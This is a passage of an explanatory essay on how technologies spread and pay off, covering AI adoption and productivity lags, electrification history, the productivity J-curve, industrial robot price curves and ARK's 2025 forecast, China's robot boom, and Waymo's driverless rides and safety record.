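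This estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast. With a ceiling of 72%, the model puts adoption at about 57% in August 2025, when the survey found 54.6%. Adoption has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, with no sign yet of flattening. The early surge may also have come from people who were especially keen, in which case the rest could follow more slowly and still bring the total close to 100%. Even a correct estimate could soon be out of date because AI keeps getting better and cheaper, just as Griliches's estimates for hybrid corn became outdated.

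Forecasters can also ask potential adopters about their plans, as Lilien and colleagues recommend. Over short periods, American firms have predicted their own use of AI accurately. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the actual share at 19.8% in early May. In mid-2026, according to the think tank EIG, firms expected a further rise of about 4 percentage points within six months, which is close to what happened.

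Executives expect little change over longer periods. In a survey of seven countries that the Stanford monitor reports, only 4% of firms on balance expected to start using AI in the next three years. Firms in most of the countries expected to use less generative AI but more of other kinds, such as robotics and autonomous vehicles. If they are right, the number of firms that use AI is already close to levelling off. But nobody has yet been able to check a three-year forecast of this kind, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week may not be well placed to make one.

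## Why might economic effects lag behind adoption?

A firm can use a new technology for years before getting much more done. In the 1980s American businesses were buying computers quickly, but their productivity, the amount they produced from a given amount of labour and capital, grew slowly. The economist Robert Solow pointed out this mismatch in 1987, and it became known as the productivity paradox. The economic historian Paul David thought the same thing had happened before, and his *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

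### Forty years of factory electrification

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery a year later, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, as fasterplease notes in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

In a typical factory of the time, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

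The first factory owners to buy large electric motors usually put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could also build lighter, single-storey buildings and change one department without shutting down the rest.

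David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mostly to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity also had to get cheaper, which it did after about 1914 as utilities built large power stations and regional networks. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

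The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 220 | 107 |

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright credit the combination of electricity and changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages after inflation were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour well.

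Britain gained less from electrification than the United States did. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, while in American manufacturing it was more than 5% in the 1920s. Slow adoption can't be the whole reason, because British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright suspect that schooling mattered, since American employers could hire many high-school graduates who were easy to train.

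They also warn against using the dynamo's history to predict the future. That history is a good reason not to give up on a technology that has yet to raise productivity, but it does not show that productivity must eventually surge, because a technology that will never do much also starts with a long period without gains.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work, and official statistics miss much of it. If a firm buys a computer, statisticians count the purchase as investment. If its staff spend months learning new procedures, the firm also gains something that lasts, but statisticians record only the wages. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) examines how this affects measured productivity.

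Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of services a year. It adopts software that immediately makes everyone 5% more productive. For two years, ten employees redesign the business instead of serving customers. Their work creates $2.1 million of uncounted assets, such as better procedures. These assets then bring in $0.42 million a year, or 20% of their cost.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
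|---|---|---|---|
| Employees serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Sales | $10 million | $9.45 million | $10.92 million |
| Uncounted assets created that year | 0 | $1.05 million | 0 |
| Measured productivity, compared with before | – | −5.5% | +9.2% |
| True productivity, compared with before | – | +5% | +5% |

The statistician first sees a fall and then a gain of 9.2%. The extra sales in year 3 are real, but the firm had to give up sales earlier to get some of them. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

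For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the error. With one type of investment, it is:

understatement of productivity growth = u × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here u is the uncounted spending that goes with each dollar of counted investment, and s is counted investment as a share of output. If u is 3 and s is 1%, and investment grows by 40% a year while capital grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, even if firms are still spending heavily on reorganisation. If investment then grows more slowly than capital, official figures overstate productivity growth.

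To estimate u, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how much more a company's shares and debts were worth than its recorded assets. In the 2021 version of their paper, they calculated that counting the hidden assets connected with computers and software would raise the level of American productivity by 15.9% at the end of 2017, compared with 11.3% in 2004. The gap was still widening, so computing as a whole had apparently not reached the part of the curve where official figures overstate productivity growth.

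This method relies on investors to value companies correctly. Monopoly power or a stock-market bubble would also raise a company's value above its recorded assets, and could be mistaken for hidden investment.

In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could explain why American economic growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points a year, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. In 2016, companies' measured investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion. AI could account for the shortfall if each measured dollar came with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured spending. That ratio is plausible given earlier estimates for computers, but it explains only a single year. To hold growth down year after year, the unmeasured spending would have to *increase* by about $107 billion every year. The researchers doubted that AI explained much of the slowdown before 2017, and their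 revised paper describes AI's effects as small but growing.

The J-curve depends more on how much AI's customers spend on changing the way they work than on spending on data centres. Statisticians count most data-centre spending, but customers' spending on these changes is much harder to observe, so we can't tell from today's data-centre boom where AI is on the curve.

### What has AI done to productivity and profits so far?

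In a Federal Reserve staff review published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity growth so far. Growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They expect larger effects later.

Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls with investors, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis of 490,000 calls (Lichtenberg, *Fed study*, 2026). But the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds no clear effect in aggregate data. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) report gains, though measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg,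 *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 2026).

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not risen. This share doesn't measure the size of the effects, so the average gain could still have grown. Competition can also keep productivity gains from showing up in profits. If every accounting firm halves the time an audit takes, the firms may have to cut their fees, and their clients get the benefit.

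AI's economic effects are harder to measure because the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026) therefore had to estimate them indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model links AI with higher productivity, but the result depends on how they set up the model.

Light use alone may explain the small effects. In slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites an estimate that generative AI assists with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saves a quarter of that time, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. Bick and colleagues' range of 1% to 7% of hours would double the gain. Even the largest of these gains could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations if it were spread over several years.

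### A projection with a borrowed timetable

Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, combines estimates of what AI can do with the speed at which earlier technologies spread. The long-run gain comes from a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu:

gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of income

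Arnon estimates that 40% of American GDP is exposed to AI and that automating 23% of the exposed tasks will be profitable, so AI would affect about 9% of GDP. He expects this share to grow to about 15% over two decades, and the saving in labour costs to rise from 25% to 40%. Multiplying 15% by 40% gives 6%. If labour's share is around 60%, the final gain is 3.6%, close to the 3.7% Arnon projects for 2075.

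To estimate when the gain will arrive, Arnon looked at personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Each reached 40% to 50% of workers within about a decade and then spread much more slowly. If AI spreads at a similar pace, Arnon estimates that it added 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and will add 0.09 points in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. GDP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 than without AI.

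Arnon assumes that AI will follow the historical delay, so the projection isn't evidence that it will. By the simplest measure, AI is already ahead of that timetable, since 45% of workers used it three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. But Arnon's model depends on the share of profitable tasks for which firms use AI, which is probably much lower.

Faster adoption would bring the gain forward without making it larger. Even if the full 3.7% arrived within ten years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. A much larger effect would require AI to take over more tasks, save more on each, or speed up innovation, an effect Arnon leaves out. His savings figure is also based on studies of early tools, some of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

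### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI's largest effects will take decades, because better AI changes the economy only after people have built products with it, adopted them and reorganised their work. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

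Narayanan's slides give each stage an example and a way to measure it:

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Economic effects may lag because development, adoption and adaptation each take time. A model can be capable without being reliable enough to sell, and the bar exam tests only a small part of what lawyers do. People then need time to learn how to use a product. Adaptation may require new business models, laws and professional norms, as electrification required new factories. Slow adoption also slows development, because developers have used up most of what AI can learn from the internet and now need experience from real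 use.

Radiology is Narayanan's main example of a forecast based on capability going wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital's approval process does not get shorter just because a model is more capable. They called their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. But a claim that weak doesn't imply that economic effects will take decades. Someone can accept that many steps lie between capability and impact and still expect AI to complete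 them in five years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on AI's power. They call it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more. They add that researchers who identify a bottleneck should also look for ways to ease it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they should ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster.

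The four theses that open the November essay don't mention decades. If institutions can remove some of the bottlenecks, the length of the delay depends on what they choose to do, and we can't predict those choices from the history of electrification.

### Frey's case for a weaker boom

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI's boom will match the computer's, even when it comes. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that computers saved time on calculation and on finding information, and that people could mostly trust the results. A spreadsheet does not make up its sums. AI produces the writing or code itself and can be wrong in convincing ways, so somebody who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this the verification tax:

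net saving = time saved by producing a draft with AI − time spent checking it

If AI saves 50 minutes on an hour-long task but checking its output takes 20 minutes, the net saving is 30 minutes. If checking takes 60 minutes, the worker would have finished sooner without AI.

Frey cites two studies with very different results. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%. Their tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge. In the other, METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers working on their own software took about 19% longer when they could use AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its work.

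Frey is right that time spent checking can wipe out a gain, but we can't predict from old studies how much time checking will take in the future. The programmers used tools from early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Since then, METR has measured horizons of up to 27 hours. More reliable AI needs less checking, just as firms do not usually redo all the work of a trusted employee. But checking a week of AI's work may be harder than checking a paragraph, and a mistake is more expensive when an AI agent can move money. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer juniors and eventually run short of people who can check AI's work.

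### Why AI could escape the delay

Not everyone accepts the comparison with electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That would not make the essay wrong, but there are better reasons to think AI could avoid much of the delay.

AI may be able to do much of its own integration work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files into a usable format, draft new procedures and teach employees to follow them. These tasks are some of the uncounted costs in the J-curve, and if AI makes them much cheaper, the dip should be shorter and shallower. As agents get better, they might then speed up their own adoption.

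Users also need little new equipment, because most offices already have computers, whereas electrifying a factory properly could mean scrapping buildings and machines that still worked. (This advantage largely disappears for robots.)

Finally, AI improves while it spreads, and a company that has connected a model to its systems can often replace that model with a better one in days. By contrast, a factory that had bought one big motor to turn its shafts had to rebuild before it could benefit from giving each machine its own motor.

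Firms that adopt AI late may catch up by copying methods from earlier adopters. The history of electrification offers some support for this. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories caught up with American ones because they could copy methods that had taken the Americans decades to work out. New firms can also design their work around AI from the start.

Rapid improvement can also make a firm wait, though. A firm gains little by spending a year building a system around today's model if next year's model will make most of it unnecessary. Some integration work is also limited by things other than skill, such as other people's consent or the time a process takes. AI can draft a contract that makes a supplier liable for an agent's mistakes, but the supplier still has to sign it. AI can also plan a clinical trial, but if the trial has to follow patients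 for five years, better planning won't shorten that period.

### What would count against each side?

The case for a long delay would be much weaker if hospitals, banks and other heavily regulated organisations showed large productivity gains within a year or two of getting new AI tools. It would also be weaker if AI agents did most of the integration work with few staff, or if the time between a new capability and its routine use in firms fell from years to months. Rising user numbers alone would not weaken it, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect early adoption to come well before adaptation.

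The case for a short delay would be much weaker if AI kept improving quickly for several more years but firms still needed as many people and as much time to install it as they do now. It would also be much weaker if companies that had used AI heavily since 2024 were no more productive by 2030 than similar companies that had not.

Frey's argument implies a narrower prediction, that checking will keep using up much of the time AI saves. That prediction would be wrong if checking time per task fell sharply without more errors reaching customers. Under the J-curve account, firms that spent the most on reorganisation should eventually become more productive than firms that only bought the tools. If they don't, hidden investment is a poor explanation for weak productivity.

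The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, with Brynjolfsson taking the optimistic side, as Marketplace reports in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The bet is an imperfect test of AI's impact because productivity growth had picked up before generative AI could have had much effect, so Brynjolfsson could win without AI being the reason.

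The small effects measured so far are consistent with both views. If reorganisation takes decades, AI should have had little effect on productivity four years after ChatGPT's launch. The same is true even if capable agents can greatly shorten the process, because such agents are very new and most workers use AI lightly.

It may be hard for a while to tell from productivity data whether AI's effect will stay small or grow rapidly. Arnon estimates AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.01 percentage points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. A contribution that tripled every year would match both figures but reach 2.4 points by 2030, compared with 0.18 in Arnon's projection.

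## Have industrial robots followed a learning curve?

Factory robots have a much longer record than generative AI. General Motors put the first one to work in 1961, and the United Nations began compiling statistics on them in 1973. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, now publishes figures every year. It counts machines that can be reprogrammed for different jobs and move along at least three axes. Its count includes the arms that weld car bodies but not lifts, looms or the self-driving carts in warehouses.

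### What has happened to prices?

*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) calculates each country's average robot price by dividing the value of its robot market by the number of robots delivered. The table gives some of the results in thousands of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1990 | 2001 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112 | 82 | 64 | 53 |
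| Germany | 99 | 47 | 85 | 50 |
| South Korea | – | 23 | 26 | 22 |
| China | – | – | 64 | 32 |

The North American price fell by 2.6% a year on average, while the South Korean price hardly changed after 2001. The German price nearly doubled between 2001 and 2009, partly because the euro rose against the dollar.

In averages like these, a small arm that sorts chocolates counts as one robot, and so does a large one that lifts car doors. Many recent robots are small and cheap, so the average price can fall even if no model gets cheaper.

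The IFR tried to solve this problem for 1990 to 2005. Five manufacturers each reported list prices and technical characteristics for two models. The IFR gave the control computer a weight of 20% and valued its improvements using American computer prices. It gave mechanical parts that improve over time, such as drives, a weight of 40%, and assumed that their cost rises in proportion to gains in payload, accuracy, speed and reach. Casings and other unchanging parts made up the remaining 40%.

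Robot prices fell much faster when adjusted for quality. According to *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005), robots cost 46% less in 2004 than in 1990 at fixed exchange rates, but a robot of the same performance cost less than a quarter as much. These are declines of about 4% and 10% a year, and the second is close to the rate for solar panels. But the faster rate depends on the IFR's assumptions, and a factory that had no use for extra accuracy gained less than the index implies. The IFR stopped producing the index after 2005 because it took a lot of work and raised confidentiality problems.

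Cumulative output of industrial robots roughly tripled between 1990 and 2004, which is about 1.6 doublings. Their price fell by about 32% per doubling without quality adjustment and by nearly 60% with it. But these estimates use only the first and last years, so they can't show whether the percentage stayed constant, as Wright's law requires.

### A forecast for 2025

In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), the investment firm ARK used Wright's law to predict that a robot arm would cost less than $11,000 in 2025 and that sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. Korus assumed that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by about 50%, a larger reduction than for any technology in Lafond and colleagues' table, including hard disks.

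The research firm Interact Analysis provides a price series for checking this. The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025) gives average revenue per robot as about $31,100 in 2018. Getting from there to $11,000 takes a fall of 65%. (Korus expected a fall of 50% to 60%, which implies a lower starting price.) If every doubling halves the price, the number of doublings needed, n, is:

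0.5^n = 0.35, so n = ln(0.35) / ln(0.5) ≈ 1.5

Cumulative output would have to grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Manufacturers had made roughly 4 million robots by the end of 2018, so they needed to make about 7 million more in seven years. That was plausible if annual sales were rising toward 3.4 million.

Sales in 2025 were only about a sixth of that. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports just over 600,000 installations, while Interact Analysis' *Annual industrial robot shipments ‘will reach more than 760k units in 2030’* (2026) counts 549,555. Manufacturers made about 3.5 million robots from 2019 to 2025, so cumulative output grew by only about 0.9 doublings.

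The price forecast was also far off. Average revenue per robot was $25,600 in 2024, and Interact Analysis's growth forecasts imply about $25,000 for 2025. That is close to the Boston Consulting Group's prediction of roughly $24,000, which Korus had called far too conservative.

A price of $25,000 after 0.9 doublings means that the price fell about 21% per doubling. The table shows what the 2025 price would have been if ARK had been right about output, about the reduction per doubling, or about both.

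| | Output doubles 1.5 times, as ARK needed | Output doubles 0.9 times, as happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50% reduction per doubling, as ARK assumed | $11,000 | $17,000 |
| 21% reduction per doubling, as happened | $22,000 | $25,000 |

ARK's assumed cost reduction was a larger error than its sales forecast. Correcting only the sales forecast would have given a prediction of $17,000, while correcting only the cost reduction would have given $22,000, much closer to the actual figure.

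That conclusion depends on not adjusting prices for inflation. American consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2025, so $25,000 in 2025 was worth about $20,000 in 2018 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by about 40% per doubling. If ARK's $11,000 was also in 2018 dollars, its assumed 50% decline per doubling was fairly close, and its sales forecast was the larger error.

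The two errors also reinforced each other. ARK based its sales forecast on how buyers had responded to earlier price cuts, and its price forecast on how much it expected manufacturers to sell, so too much optimism about either would make both forecasts too optimistic.

Even the 21% partly reflects lower profits rather than lower costs. Interact Analysis reports that competition squeezed manufacturers' margins and that many newer brands gave up profit to gain market share. In China, average revenue per collaborative robot (one designed to work next to people) fell by 7.9% in 2024 but only 0.35% in 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. A price war that is ending explains this slowdown better than a learning curve does, because manufacturers don't suddenly stop gaining production experience.

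Robot prices have fallen slowly mainly because production grows slowly. At the recent pace, cumulative output takes nearly eight years to double, compared with about two for solar panels. Robots got about 3% cheaper a year between 2018 and 2025, or 6% to 7% after inflation. The prices of AI services have at least halved each year.

### Why a cheaper arm may not sell

Robots became much cheaper relative to workers between 1990 and 2004. As wages and benefits per employee in rich countries more than doubled, an index of robot prices relative to labour costs fell from 100 to 27, or to 11 after adjusting for quality. Yet factories bought only about a fifth more robots in 2004 than in 1990. *Technical reports*, a summary of the United Nations' robot statistics, shows that annual installations did not pass their 1990 record until 1997.

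Japan's economic stagnation explains some of this. Japan bought 74% of the world's new robots in 1990, before its economy stagnated, and its share had dropped to 50% by 1997. Buyers also have to pay for much more than the robot arm.

Jurkat and colleagues report the IFR's estimate that the robot itself makes up about a third of the cost of an installed system. The rest goes on computers, software and peripheral equipment. Depending on the job, a factory may need a gripper shaped for its products, conveyors that deliver each part in the right position, fences and sensors that keep people safe, and an engineer to program and test the system.

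If the arm costs $25,000, the system costs about $75,000. Halving the arm's price would cut the total by only a sixth. With the arm at ARK's figure of $11,000, the system would still cost $61,000, and with a free arm it would cost $50,000.

The other two-thirds of the cost is also harder to reduce through experience. A manufacturer can build the same arm thousands of times, but the installation has to suit each site. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* explains that robots made of rigid materials typically interact with their surroundings in highly prescribed and structured ways, so someone has to arrange the workplace around the robot. An engineer who has set up ten welding stations will set up the eleventh faster, but that experience is much less useful for setting up a robot to pack fish.

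Korus expected better sensors and machine learning to reduce these costs too, by making robots easier to program and letting them work outside safety cages. The IFR thinks this has begun. Collaborative robots are a partial test, since they are meant to be easier to install. Interact Analysis expects their sales to grow by 17.4% a year until 2030, compared with 5% for ordinary jointed arms. If that happens, easier installation may matter more to buyers than a cheaper arm. But nobody seems to have published a long series of installation costs, so it is unclear whether those costs follow a learning curve.

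### Which factories use robots?

High installation costs favour factories that do the same thing many times. Suppose a $75,000 system saves $1 of labour on each part. A plant that makes 25,000 parts a month recovers the cost in three months, while a workshop that makes 1,000 needs more than six years. The workshop probably also changes its products more often and has to pay for reprogramming.

IFR data cannot show how many firms own robots, because robot makers report their sales in confidence and the IFR publishes only totals. Surveys of firms in the United States and several European countries find that robots are concentrated in large manufacturers and that most small firms have none. A country can therefore have many robots even if few of its firms have adopted them.

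Electronics manufacturers and car makers buy almost half of all industrial robots. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, with 24% going to electronics and 23% to the car industry. Car makers are still the largest buyers in the United States, where they installed 13,500 of about 38,000 robots in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

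A few industries buy most robots, so one industry's investment plans can change a whole country's figures. Brazil's car industry bought about 2,100 robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and total Brazilian installations rose by 38%. The IFR thinks the increase probably came from Chinese car companies building factories there.

Robots are spreading beyond the car industry, but slowly. In 2004 orders from outside the car industry rose by 42%, which *Robot investments surge to record levels* called a significant turnaround. More than twenty years later, Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports a similar shift in China. Metal and machinery firms there installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44% more than in 2024 and almost as many as car makers did.

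### The rise of China

China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that just over 2 million robots were at work in the country in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier. Chinese robot makers outsold foreign ones there for the first time in 2024 and held 55% of the market in 2025.

China accounted for all of the world's growth in robot installations in 2025. Its installations rose by about 59,000, while the total for the rest of the world stayed at roughly 247,000. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports an 11% fall in the European Union.

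China stands out much less in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and the estimates are less reliable. The IFR originally put China's density in 2024 at 567, the third highest in the world. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, which reports the IFR's November 2026 figures, gives 193 for 2025, which puts China 19th.

China's reported robot density fell by about two-thirds because the IFR switched to employment data from China's national economic census, which include far more factory workers. The old density implied about 36 million workers, and the new one implies roughly 120 million. The revision also lowered the world average for 2024 from 177 to 132, according to the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

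### Is robot use levelling off?

Annual sales alone can't show whether the number of robots in use is still growing, because some new robots replace old ones. The IFR assumes that a robot works for exactly 12 years. If a country bought the same number every year, its stock would settle at 12 times that number. The last column of the table applies this rule to 2025 sales.

| | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 | Installed in 2025 | Stock in 2024 | Eventual stock at 2025 sales |
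|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | 0.39 million | 0.36 million |
| Germany | 469 | 25,000 | 0.28 million | 0.30 million |
| Japan | 452 | 36,200 | 0.45 million | 0.43 million |
| United States | 323 | 38,500 | 0.39 million | 0.46 million |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | 2.03 million | 4.25 million |
| World | 152 | 600,000 | 4.66 million | 7.2 million |

Robot use appears to have levelled off in South Korea and Japan. South Korean installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, about enough to replace old machines. Japan bought fewer robots in 2025 than in 2000. *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* reports that Japanese sales in 2000 were almost 47,000. Germany is close to levelling off too. In China, by contrast, the stock of robots would double even if annual sales never rose again.

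An S-curve fits some countries reasonably well, but the world total has not yet leveled off. The global stock grew by 9% in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. The world curve combines national curves that started at different times, so China's rapid growth hides the plateaus in Japan and South Korea.

Robot density is also an awkward measure for an S-curve because it has no natural maximum. Unlike the share of firms with a robot, which cannot exceed 100%, density can keep rising as factories add robots and reduce staff. South Korea already has more than one robot for every ten factory workers. If the whole world reached that density, it would have seven times as many robots as now. However, other countries may level off much lower, because South Korea specialises in cars and electronics.

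The global market for industrial robots has grown again after past pauses. Annual installations are now about seven times as high as in 1997, although a forecaster could reasonably have concluded in 1996 that the market was saturated, because installations were still below their 1990 record. Sales also recovered after falling by 21% in 2001 and stalling in 2024.

The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, and Interact Analysis expects 761,303 in 2030. Both forecasts imply steady growth of about 7% a year rather than the sudden takeoff ARK predicted. The IFR's forecasts come from a committee of robot suppliers, who have some reason to be optimistic, but Interact Analysis's forecast is only a little lower.

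Even South Korea's plateau may be temporary, as hybrid corn's was on the western plains. The IFR thinks new investment by car makers could raise South Korean robot sales in 2027.

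## Do self-driving cars and humanoid robots follow AI's curve or hardware's?

Most factory robots repeat a fixed movement in a workplace that engineers have arranged around them. Self-driving cars, however, have to cope with streets built for human drivers, and humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people so that they can work where people work. Both need AI to choose their movements and hardware to carry them out. They could get several times better each year if their progress depends mainly on AI, but if it depends mainly on hardware, they may improve and spread more like robot arms, whose prices fall by a few per cent a year.

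### Forecasts from the 2010s

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, made some of the boldest forecasts about self-driving cars. Several are collected in *Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*, a thread on an investors' forum. In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. That October he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a date the company missed.

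More careful forecasters were too early as well. *Self driving car bets* looks back on a bet, made at even odds, that self-driving cars would be working in ten cities by July 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, didn't pass ten cities until 2026, about three years late. The forecaster now thinks 30% would have been a better estimate than 50%.

The journalist Timothy Lee took the other side of a similar argument in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), staking $500 against the writer Ryan Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Avent would win if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a commercially available self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it arrived. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026.

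Lee won the bet, but according to the description of an episode of his podcast, AI Summer, he was right for the wrong reasons. He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics mattered more. He had also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, yet people in six American metropolitan areas were already taking more than 400,000 driverless rides a week when the bet came due. Avent lost because the terms required a long trip between two particular cities, and a company can operate within Phoenix for years without offering such a trip.

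### Rides, cities and cars

Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February 2026 it raised $16 billion and said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year. By the end of October it had added about nine and was operating in 15 American cities.

Counting cities makes the service look more widespread than it is. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet at the start of September, which include more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. The estimates total at least 3,600 cars, nearly 60% of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

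California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo had about 2,100 cars in its two large Californian markets, which works out to roughly 24 rides per car per day.

Growth leading up to that record was uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August. They recovered to 357,000 a week in September, only 8% above the previous peak in April.

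Neither a shortage of cars nor a lack of permission seems to have been the problem. Waymo's cars drove 18% further in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and they carried no passenger for 48% of their miles. In August the regulator increased the approved service area from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would expand into the new area gradually. This fits what Lee learned from the bet. A company that may legally serve a new county still has to prepare its cars for the area and keep enough of them near the people who want a ride.

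### Are driverless cars getting safer?

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. In 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards because people do not report every crash to the police.

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

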